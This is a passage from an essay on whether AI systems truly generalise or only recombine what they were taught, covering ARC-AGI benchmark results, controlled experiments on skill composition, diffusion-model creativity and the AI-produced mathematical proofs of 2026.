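Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) discuss another measure, called disruption. A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it instead of the work it built on. This means a paper can count as a break with the past whatever its references were. But the measure still depends on what other scientists did with the idea, and they may have had several reasons for citing the newer paper.

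These studies show that combining existing ideas is very common in science and technology. They can't show that people never do anything more, because neither patent codes nor pairs of journals would record it.

### One person or everyone

Few patented inventions came from one person starting from nothing. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covers a way of controlling a flying machine. Other people had already invented the petrol engine, the glider and arithmetic. An equally talented pair born in 1606 would not have flown, because they would have lacked what other people later found out and passed on.

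The same pattern appears in science on a smaller scale. Uzzi and colleagues found that at least a tenth of the pairs of journals cited were unusual in 36.1% of single-author papers, compared with 49.7% of papers by three or more authors. One explanation is that people from different fields have read different work. Another is that a project spanning two fields needs more people. We can't tell from these figures which is right.

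Even the skills that seem most like pure thought depend on teaching. Lake and Baroni point out that people need years of education to master mathematics, logic and programming. A little teaching can also make a large difference, as when Gick and Holyoak's hint enabled most of the people who had failed to solve the problem to succeed. Much of the human mind's apparent generality comes from people's ability to ask others for help.

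A defender of human generality can fairly reply that people created the culture too. Nobody taught the first mathematicians mathematics. But developing it took many people centuries, so it is evidence of what large numbers of people can do together over that time, and doesn't show that any one of them could do it quickly.

### What "as well as people" should mean

The criterion therefore needs to specify which people a model is compared with and what help they have. Goertzel's comparison of the language models of 2023 with humanity as a whole sets a standard that no individual could meet. Comparing a language model with one person who has no books gives the model a large advantage, because its training text contains much of what everyone else has written. A fairer comparison for a single model is with an ordinary educated adult who has access to the same reference material. If a laboratory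 sets thousands of copies of a model to work on a problem, the right comparison is with a large group of researchers.

The human standard for "leaps beyond what you've been taught" depends just as much on the kind of task. Gick and Holyoak's students set a low standard for seeing, without prompting, that an old idea solves a new problem, and a machine that managed it one time in five would do about as well. Lake and Baroni's participants set a much higher standard for learning an unfamiliar system from a few examples and using it correctly. This second ability is closer to what an employer would want from System B in the hedgerow job, which starts with a week's induction.

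It matters that people and models get the same instructions, because one hint can change the result completely. If examiners exclude people who weren't paying attention, they also shouldn't count every careless mistake a model makes. ARC-AGI-3 gives neither people nor models any instructions, but most of its games, like most psychology experiments, are short. None of the experiments described here followed people through several months in an unfamiliar job, which is how an employer would find out whether they could do it.

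## How far current AI systems generalise: benchmarks and controlled experiments

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt to give people and AI systems the same unfamiliar tasks. Chollet designed the first version to test how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the ARC Prize Foundation has since published two harder versions. In 2020 the leading language model could not solve any of the original puzzles. By November 2026 the best model scored above 95% on all three versions.

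### The first two versions

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2020, and the far more capable GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, which allowed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six. That cost about $4,560 per puzzle, whereas ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5. People were also still more accurate, with two testers scoring 97% and 98% on another private set, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*.

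Chollet thought the models before o3 worked by storing millions of small programs and fetching whichever one best matched the prompt, which fails when a puzzle needs a new program. He suggested that o3 could build one from existing pieces by searching through chains of reasoning, though he admitted that he was guessing how it worked. On his account, the older models did badly because they couldn't recombine what they had when faced with a new problem, whereas critics often complain that recombining is all language models do.

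OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody knew how much the training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. At its low setting, it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, as the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports.

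The second version has the same format, but its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Members of the public scored 60% on average. The best commercial model had reached 37.6% by December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

A system can do fairly well on these puzzles without being general in any ordinary sense. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters and cannot hold a conversation, but it scored 45% on the first version and 8% on the second. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of the first version's public test puzzles. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle, in about 20 minutes on one graphics card. GPT-4o, which was trained on a large part of the internet, scored 5%.

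### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and either presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". The model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

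The first level of each game is easy and lets the player find out what the keys do. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Random play can occasionally beat a first level, about once in 355 tries in one published game, but the designers required later levels to remain unbeaten after a million random moves.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. It gave the private games different rules from the public ones, so that practice on imitations of the public games would help less.

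The score for a level depends on how many moves the model needs:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the number of moves a typical successful person made, and a is the number the model made. If people need 10 moves and the model needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, the formula gives 1%, although in practice the test stops a model that takes five times as many moves as people do. Later levels count for more, so a model can make some progress and still score very low. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, and add up to 15. A model that completed only the first two levels, using twice as many moves as people on both, would score (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 5%.

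### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt, usually lasting no more than 20 minutes.

The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people finished each game. The designers revised or dropped any game that fewer people could finish. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games are harder, so an ordinary person would probably finish fewer than half of them.

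People's score of 100% follows from how ARC Prize selected the games and defined the baseline. It is not an average, and reading it as one would make people seem much better at these games than they are. In momom2's Shortform, a forum user who had read the whole paper called the contrast with AI's score of under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get the result they wanted. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize published the rule it used.

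Models have now caught up with the baseline, which is demanding. It is the median number of moves among players who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. A model that matches it on every level has done much better than a typical member of the public.

### Failures in spring 2026

When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better. To find out why, the foundation studied 160 recordings of their play, along with their written reasoning, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

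The most common failure was to identify what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container the right way round and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another poured the paint, but it did not infer that it had to turn the container first and then pour the paint. It scored 0%.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew from their training data. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to smash bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. People also bring old habits to new tasks. Some assumed, for example, that every word in a made-up language named a colour. But most of those people learned the unfamiliar rules from a few examples, which these models hardly ever did.

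Even a success could be misleading. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of another game in 37 moves while acting on the false assumption that a click would teleport its character. The first level happened to be forgiving enough that the error didn't matter, but on the second level the model kept acting on the same assumption and got stuck.

### Two ways of connecting a model to the games

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI objected that the test put its model at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official set-up discarded Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise the older parts of a long game.

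Chollet accepted much of this. He said that a set-up containing knowledge of the benchmark would be unfair, but that general-purpose settings available to every customer were acceptable if testers reported them along with the cost. ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. With its Standard interface, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With its Provider Adapter, the developer's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

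The interface made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score in September. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the Standard interface, which cost about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which cost about $19,000. Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one by the news site TNW, which later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under roughly comparable conditions, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% when models had only their notes, and from 38.3% to 99.9% when they could keep their reasoning.

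TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning setting was "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning with the Standard interface. That shows how much memory matters in these games. But the headline overstates the result, because the Provider Adapter contains no information about the games, so the model still has to work out the rules.

The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves and didn't have to rely only on what they had written down. The Standard interface is better for comparing models from different companies, since it treats them all alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard interface.

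The finding that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels comes from the Provider Adapter. Only moves count, so a person who moves quickly to see what happens may do worse than a machine that thinks for a long time first. Even so, a machine that merely tried everything would have needed many more moves than people did. ARC Prize observed that models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people.

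In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs while it played. In a maze patrolled by guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat, predicting the patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so this result can't be compared directly with theirs. But Astra did test and correct its theory of an unfamiliar game, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do a few months earlier.

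### What a full score shows

By late November, five models from three companies had scored above 97% on the third version, so the result did not depend on one developer's methods. But many smaller or cheaper models that did well on the first two versions still failed almost completely on the third.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
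| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small scored over 80% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scores 60%, but less than 3% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. One likely reason is that developers had trained such models on huge numbers of puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-2, as ARC Prize suspects they did with others. Another is that the games require skills the puzzles don't, such as exploring, remembering and choosing a goal over hundreds of moves. The scores may also not be fully comparable, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both interfaces. Whatever the causes, scoring above the human average on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle did not predict success on another.

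That is a reason for caution about the third version too. ARC Prize can refuse to count software written specially for its games, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Its report on Astra doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained the model on thousands of similar games. Astra still had to discover the rules of the private games, but such training could have taught it a good deal about how to discover them.

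ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI because the games are so limited, with fixed rules and definite goals. They test whether a system can learn new rules built from simple ideas such as objects, motion and symmetry, but not whether it can learn a job in which nobody is sure what counts as success.

In 2024 Chollet proposed a more practical sign that AGI has arrived, namely that it has become impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". As of March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation knew of only one general test of how well a system explores, plans and acts by itself that models had not mastered, and they have since mastered it. If the foundation cannot find another task that ordinary people do easily and the best models fail, Chollet's sign will have appeared. The foundation may next test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, but neither would be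 such a task because they are not easy for regular humans. A harder test of innovation would still be useful.

### Combining skills in controlled experiments

Because outsiders don't know what companies trained their models on, some researchers train a smaller model themselves and control its training data. This makes them much more certain about what was new to the model, but the result may not apply to the best commercial models.

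In experiments with the mathematics benchmark *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters. It got better at harder versions of familiar problems but mostly failed to combine skills or find new strategies. Even on the harder versions, its score rose by only eight points in geometry, compared with 53 for logic puzzles.

They also tested four of the best reasoning models of early 2025, without training them further. The models did well on easy problems, but their scores fell towards zero as the problems got bigger. In one family of letter puzzles, a simple program could have solved the hardest ones by keeping track of 36 cases, but the models never solved them, even with dozens of attempts. As problems about tables of numbers got larger, DeepSeek-R1 calculated less and guessed more, although the calculations it did do were usually right. Companies have since released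 much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what models could do in late 2026.

The failure to combine skills has an explanation that doesn't depend on the strength of the model. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first taught it artificial functions that change strings of letters. For instance, f might reverse a string and g might double its last letter, so f turns "cat" into "tac" and g turns "tac" into "tacc". They wanted to know whether the model could work out g(f("cat")) if it had only used the functions separately.

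Whether the model learned to combine functions depended on how it was trained. When it was rewarded for correct answers on single functions, it became excellent at those but still couldn't combine them. When it was rewarded for combining two functions, it learned to combine pairs it had not practised, and then three or more. This ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already had the basic skills for it. Training the model to imitate correct answers to the same problems had none of these effects.

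OMEGA's model was trained on its two skills only separately, so its failure is consistent with what Yuan and colleagues found. The two experiments show that training a model of this size on skills one at a time doesn't teach it to combine them, but they don't show that language models can't combine skills.

*Select and Improve* (2026), by other researchers, reports limits to this in a similar experiment with chains of small calculations. Rewards taught the model to solve chains of three to five parts if it had already seen some worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the same rewards had no effect, although the model could do every part separately. This conflicts with the earlier result, in which rewards alone seemed to be enough. One possible explanation is that rewards can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, because a model that never combines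 two steps correctly never gets a reward for doing so.

The effect also appears with ordinary problems, not just made-up functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports training four models on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first supplies a number needed for the second. It compares them with models trained on single problems, testing both groups on chains of three, which none of the models had practised.

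| Parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training a model on tasks that combine skills also seems to improve the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improves the combined tasks, according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). For example, developers who want an AI agent to book trips may do better to train it on whole bookings than on searching for flights and filling in forms separately.

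People often fail to notice that something they already know applies to a new problem, and most of these experiments don't test for this difficulty. Gick and Holyoak's students could use an earlier story once they had a hint, but few thought of it unprompted. Chained problems always include the hint, since a question that asks for g(f("cat")) names the two functions and gives their order. OMEGA's combined problems don't include it, which may be another reason its model did so badly.

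An experiment by Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also leaves the choice to the model. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player has to make a target number from several given numbers. To make 24 from 8, 2, 3 and 1, for example, we can write (8 − 2) × (3 + 1). After training by rewards, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had practised on, and found solutions whose structure it had not seen before. It learned balanced solutions like this one first, since they split into two easy halves. It had persistent trouble with solutions that nest to the right, such as making 24 from 8, 3, 8 and 3:

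8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

That problem is also known to be hard for people. Countdown is still a narrow domain with only four operations, but the model had to find the right combination on its own.

### Models that know nothing else

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues went further and trained a model without any ordinary text. They asked whether a model that writes out its reasoning is really reasoning or only imitating reasoning it has seen. Their model learned two operations on groups of four letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE would become NCCYR. The other moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE would become EAPPL.

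They then changed the test in three ways, using new combinations of operations, chains of a different length, and questions in a different format. The model did well on cases close to its training but became unreliable after even moderate changes, and sometimes its fluent reasoning contradicted its answer. They call such reasoning "a brittle mirage" and compare it with a reply in which Google's Gemini correctly explained that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year.

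The model was extremely small, with about 50,000 parameters in its main layers, compared with 8 billion in the experiment on combining functions. Zhao and colleagues also tried other sizes and designs, but a model trained only on two operations on letters has learned very little that could help it with a third. A large model's training text contains thousands of kinds of procedure. The result is good evidence that writing out steps doesn't by itself enable a model to generalise, but it shows little about what a model with far more knowledge can do.

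They also offer a mathematical argument. Leaving out a term that becomes small when there are many training examples, it says:

test error ≤ training error + Λ × Δ

Δ (delta) measures how much the test cases differ from the training cases, and Λ (lambda) is a constant that depends on the model and the task. The paper concludes that the difference between training and test cases limits how well a model can reason. But the formula only sets an upper limit on the error. When Δ is large, the formula no longer guarantees that the error will be low, but it doesn't imply that the error will be high.

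Generalisation is better understood in image generators, because we can say quite exactly how some of them make new images. Many of them are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli begin *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (2024) by asking why real networks produce new images, when a network that learned this task perfectly would only reproduce its training images.

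Their answer is that two limitations prevent the networks from learning the task perfectly. Each part of the network processes only a small patch of the picture, and it processes a patch in the same way wherever it appears. The network therefore assembles a mosaic from patches of different training images, in which only neighbouring patches have to fit together. This helps explain pictures of hands with too many fingers, since no part of the network processes the whole hand.

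Kamb and Ganguli turned this idea into a formula that needs only the training images, not a trained network. Given the same starting noise as a real network, the formula typically accounted for about 95% of the variation in the picture the network produced. The figure fell to about 77% for networks that can also relate distant parts of a picture, as most commercial image generators can.

These networks literally recombine pieces of their training data, which lets them make an enormous number of new pictures. But the theory covers only small networks and simple pictures, and it does not explain language models. A language model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game is not fitting together patches of old games in this sense. GPT-5.5 did something a little like that when it treated a new game as Breakout, and it failed.

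### Original research

In all these tests, somebody already knew the answer or at least the rules. In research, the problem may have no solution, and nobody can say in advance which ideas will help. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues cited one early success, a system described by Steve Hsu that proposed ideas in quantum physics, checked them and produced new results. They expected more such results in fields that models' training already covers well, but considered machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" to be science fiction. We can't tell from one success how often such systems fail or how they compare with people.

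In principle, a tester could compare a model with human researchers more directly. If researchers had found a better method for training AI but not yet published it, the tester could give the model a budget for experiments and ask it to find a method that works as well. If the researchers' method raised a score by 20 points and the model's raised it by five, the model would have achieved a quarter of the researchers' gain.

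Such a test would come much closer than any puzzle to the invention Hassabis demands, although a training method is a much smaller achievement than general relativity. Most people would make no progress on the test, so a fair comparison would be with several trained researchers who had the same budget and had not heard of the method either.

A model that already knew of the method from its training data could not show this way that it can invent. Testing it would still be useful, because if it also failed to make the method work, some of the difficulty would lie in carrying out the idea rather than in thinking of it.

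For research questions without a score to improve, specialists in the subject would have to judge the results. A program can check whether a grid of colours is correct or a calculation equals 24, but not whether a finding is worth having.

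## Whether the mathematical proofs of 2026 are recombination or invention

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved a series of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody had published proofs of these theorems, so the models couldn't have copied them from their training text. In that respect, the theorems are a cleaner test of invention than Hassabis's proposal that a machine rediscover relativity, which requires the examiner to keep the answer out of the training data. We can examine each proof to see which parts mathematicians already had.

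People draw opposite conclusions from the 2026 proofs. Some of the proofs contain constructions that experts had never seen, which looks like the kind of generalisation beyond training that the test requires. But people had posed the problems and computers could check the answers, so a sceptic can say that finding the proofs took only a large enough search through known techniques.

### A new code for unique games

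The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and it is about puzzles like this one. A thousand people each choose a digit, and each rule links the digits of two people. For example, Bob's digit must be Ann's plus 3, starting again at 0 after 9. If some choice of digits obeys every rule, it is easy to find. We try a digit for Ann, which fixes Bob's digit, then the digits of everyone linked to Bob, and so on.

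Now suppose that even the best choice of numbers breaks one rule in a hundred. Following the rules from person to person fails as soon as we use one of the broken rules, and we don't know which those are. The conjecture says that, if the range of numbers is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell such a puzzle from one where no choice obeys more than 1% of the rules. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) sums this up by saying that such problems can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is enough.

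Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 groups of papers in OpenAI's October release of AI proofs and tried to separate what each proof reused from what was new. Much of the Unique Games proof was familiar, including a theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra about which strategies can pass a certain kind of test.

The new part is a code that turns a short answer into a much longer string of bits, along with a way of adding random noise to the string. The noise hardly ever changes the answer that an honest decoder reads. If a cheat relies on many independent sums of bits from the string, the noise changes at least one of those sums with a probability of at least 1/8. That leaves only cheats who rely on a few sums, and the older theorem already covered those. The new proof changes the noise but keeps the simpler test. In 2018 other researchers had proposed a more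 complicated test for the same purpose, but couldn't fit it into the rest of the argument.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the proof the night it came out. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". It was neither the "long code" nor the "short code", and she called it "alien craziness". She still thought there might be a more natural proof.

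Both judgements are early. Moshkovitz had spent one evening on a paper she found almost unreadable, and Xie relied on AI readings and a limited literature search. But they agree, and Moshkovitz knew the earlier codes well.

### Conjectures that experts believed

In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Suppose we place some dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one centimetre apart. Erdős thought the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of dots. The model found a way to place the dots that gives more pairs than he thought possible. It used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved the result within weeks, as Quanta Magazine reported.

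Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. His employer would have gained from a bolder claim, which makes this one more credible. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress on the conjecture because they believed it was true.

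Something similar may have happened with 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the standard methods take about *n*² steps. Many computer scientists assumed that no method could have an exponent below 2, and argued from this that other problems were hard too. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponent to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. They also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

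For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps. The result matters because it shows the assumption was false. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, so we can't judge the model's originality from their paper alone.

In another case, Quanta Magazine reports that AI helped to find a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Trying to refute a conjecture is routine, though dropping an assumption that everyone shares can be a great achievement, as it was when Einstein gave up universal time. A failed attempt is also a much smaller loss for a laboratory using AI than for a person. A mathematician might spend three years looking for a counterexample that doesn't exist, while a laboratory can set some copies of a model to prove a statement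 and others to refute it.

### Old theorems in new places

Xie found that the proofs often applied an established theorem where nobody seemed to have used it before. One example is the proof that Thompson's group F, which is much studied in algebra, is not amenable. Roughly speaking, a group is amenable if there is a fair way to average over all its members. The proof assigns members of the group to points in an infinite-dimensional ball, then uses a map that moves every point of the ball by at least some fixed distance. If the group were amenable, averaging would lead to a point that the map hardly moved, but no such point exists. Benyamini and Sternfeld had published the theorem about such maps in 1983. This new use of their theorem is a good example of what Boden called combinational creativity.

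Finding out how much of a proof is new can take a lot of work. The Komlós conjecture is about adding up arrows, each no longer than 1, in a space with any number of dimensions. It says that we can always choose which arrows to reverse so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed limit, however many arrows there are. An AI research agent found the first proof, which used many advanced techniques and put the limit at about 7.5.

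*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) explains that much of this machinery is unnecessary unless one needs the best possible bound. It presents an elementary proof based on one by Karingula and Lovett. Bansal's exposition of a third proof highlights how its approach differed from earlier attempts. So a proof may look strange to experts partly because it contains material it doesn't need. Moshkovitz's "alien" code may also look more ordinary once it is simplified, though that wouldn't mean anyone had thought of it before.

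### Ideas the model may have been given

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow allow a smooth flow to "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's September proof shows that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The force makes the problem easier. For a fluid of density 1, the equations give the force needed to produce any chosen flow:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

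Here f is the force, u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and ν is its viscosity. We can therefore start with a flow that blows up and calculate the force. The hard part is choosing the flow so that the force stays smooth at the moment of blow-up. Scientific American noted that some experts might call this a loophole, since they had imagined the problem without a force. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that needs no force.

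Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method for its September proof after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company rejected all the allegations about the proof's origins. Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck would not tell him whether the model had been trained on users' data, which might have included his own prompts.

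If Buckmaster is right, the model carried out somebody else's plan, which would still be impressive, but it did not come up with the key idea. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the model had processed. This is the same problem as test contamination, except that the model may have seen an unpublished idea rather than a test question. The idea may not have been purely human either, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using AI tools.

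Earlier human work was also important to OpenAI's October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The new proof shows that the version without matter is well defined. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof rests on.

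Missing credit makes a proof look more original than it is. Xie found other examples of this. The proof of a faster theoretical limit for multiplying matrices follows a template that Alman and Li had published earlier in 2026, but doesn't cite it. For a theorem about charged particles, the summary of the model's reasoning cites a closely related 2025 paper six times, but the finished manuscript never mentions it.

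### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion. A standard formula overestimates this count by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we are counting up to. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine the size of these errors.

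On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Alpöge said that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to 60,000 pages, and that he expected most of it to be unnecessary.

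No person has read the whole proof, so nobody can yet say whether it contains a new idea or what that idea is. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". For now, then, this proof is among the least useful for deciding between invention and recombination, although it is the most famous of the year.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, a celebrated move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The comparison fits the shock each caused better than it fits their originality. Go professionals could see the whole board and soon worked out what the move was for.

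Experts were able to read an earlier and much smaller result. In August, a research version of Claude made progress on a question about the distribution of primes. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

### Why a checker isn't enough

The way these systems work gives the sceptic some support. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes using copies of an Anthropic model to look for existing ideas, propose new ones, and combine and test them. The theorem is, roughly, that on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Turturean chose the problem, and Lean checked the proof. For Navier–Stokes, Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports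 that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time in total.

In principle, a computer could find any proof written in Lean by listing all possible texts, shortest first, and checking each one, but as with sets of ideas, there are far too many to try. With 50 characters to choose from, there are about 10^170 texts of only 100 characters, and the Lean version of the Unique Games proof fills 475 files. A checker can reject a bad proof, but it can't show whether the approach behind it was promising. The agents must have chosen well among unfamiliar combinations, because otherwise a century of agent time would not have produced a proof.

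The search explanation fits some earlier results much better. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months. By contrast, experts had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for 24 years.

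Because a program can check proofs, developers can reward a model for correct ones as many times as they like, so a modern model has had an enormous amount of practice at proving theorems before it proves a new one. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about how well it would do in fields such as history or management, where no program can mark its practice.

### Applying the same standard to people

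A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for 12 years without AI. Vakil had planned to give specialists another year to check it. Whether or not it is correct, the manuscript shows what an ambitious human attempt involves.

The Chinese technology site APPSO describes the methods and earlier results that Masullo used. John Tate rewrote the zeta function as a set of integrals in 1950. André Weil found a formula relating the primes to its zeros. Alain Connes developed this into another formula in 1998, but only for a finite number of primes at a time. Masullo used a standard coordinate system for infinite-dimensional spaces to try to extend Connes's formula to all the primes. His most unusual step was to choose a coarser way of measuring distance than his predecessors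 had, so that only zeros inside a narrow strip would affect the result.

If the AI proofs count as recombination because they combine known tools with a new choice, then so do Masullo's manuscript and recent human work on unique games. In September, Minzer and two doctoral students hurried out a proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, after hearing rumours about OpenAI. They too relied on a new error-correcting code, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Both the human and AI proofs combine a new code with a framework that others had built.

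Sometimes the human proof looks more like a mechanical search than the AI proof does. Suppose we want to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are not enough by constructing a network of 1,581 points with the help of a computer. OpenAI's October release includes a proof that five colours are not enough either. It shows that if any colouring works, however irregular, then so does a better-behaved kind that mathematicians can analyse with calculus-like methods. Xie notes that the proof uses neither a large network nor a computer search.

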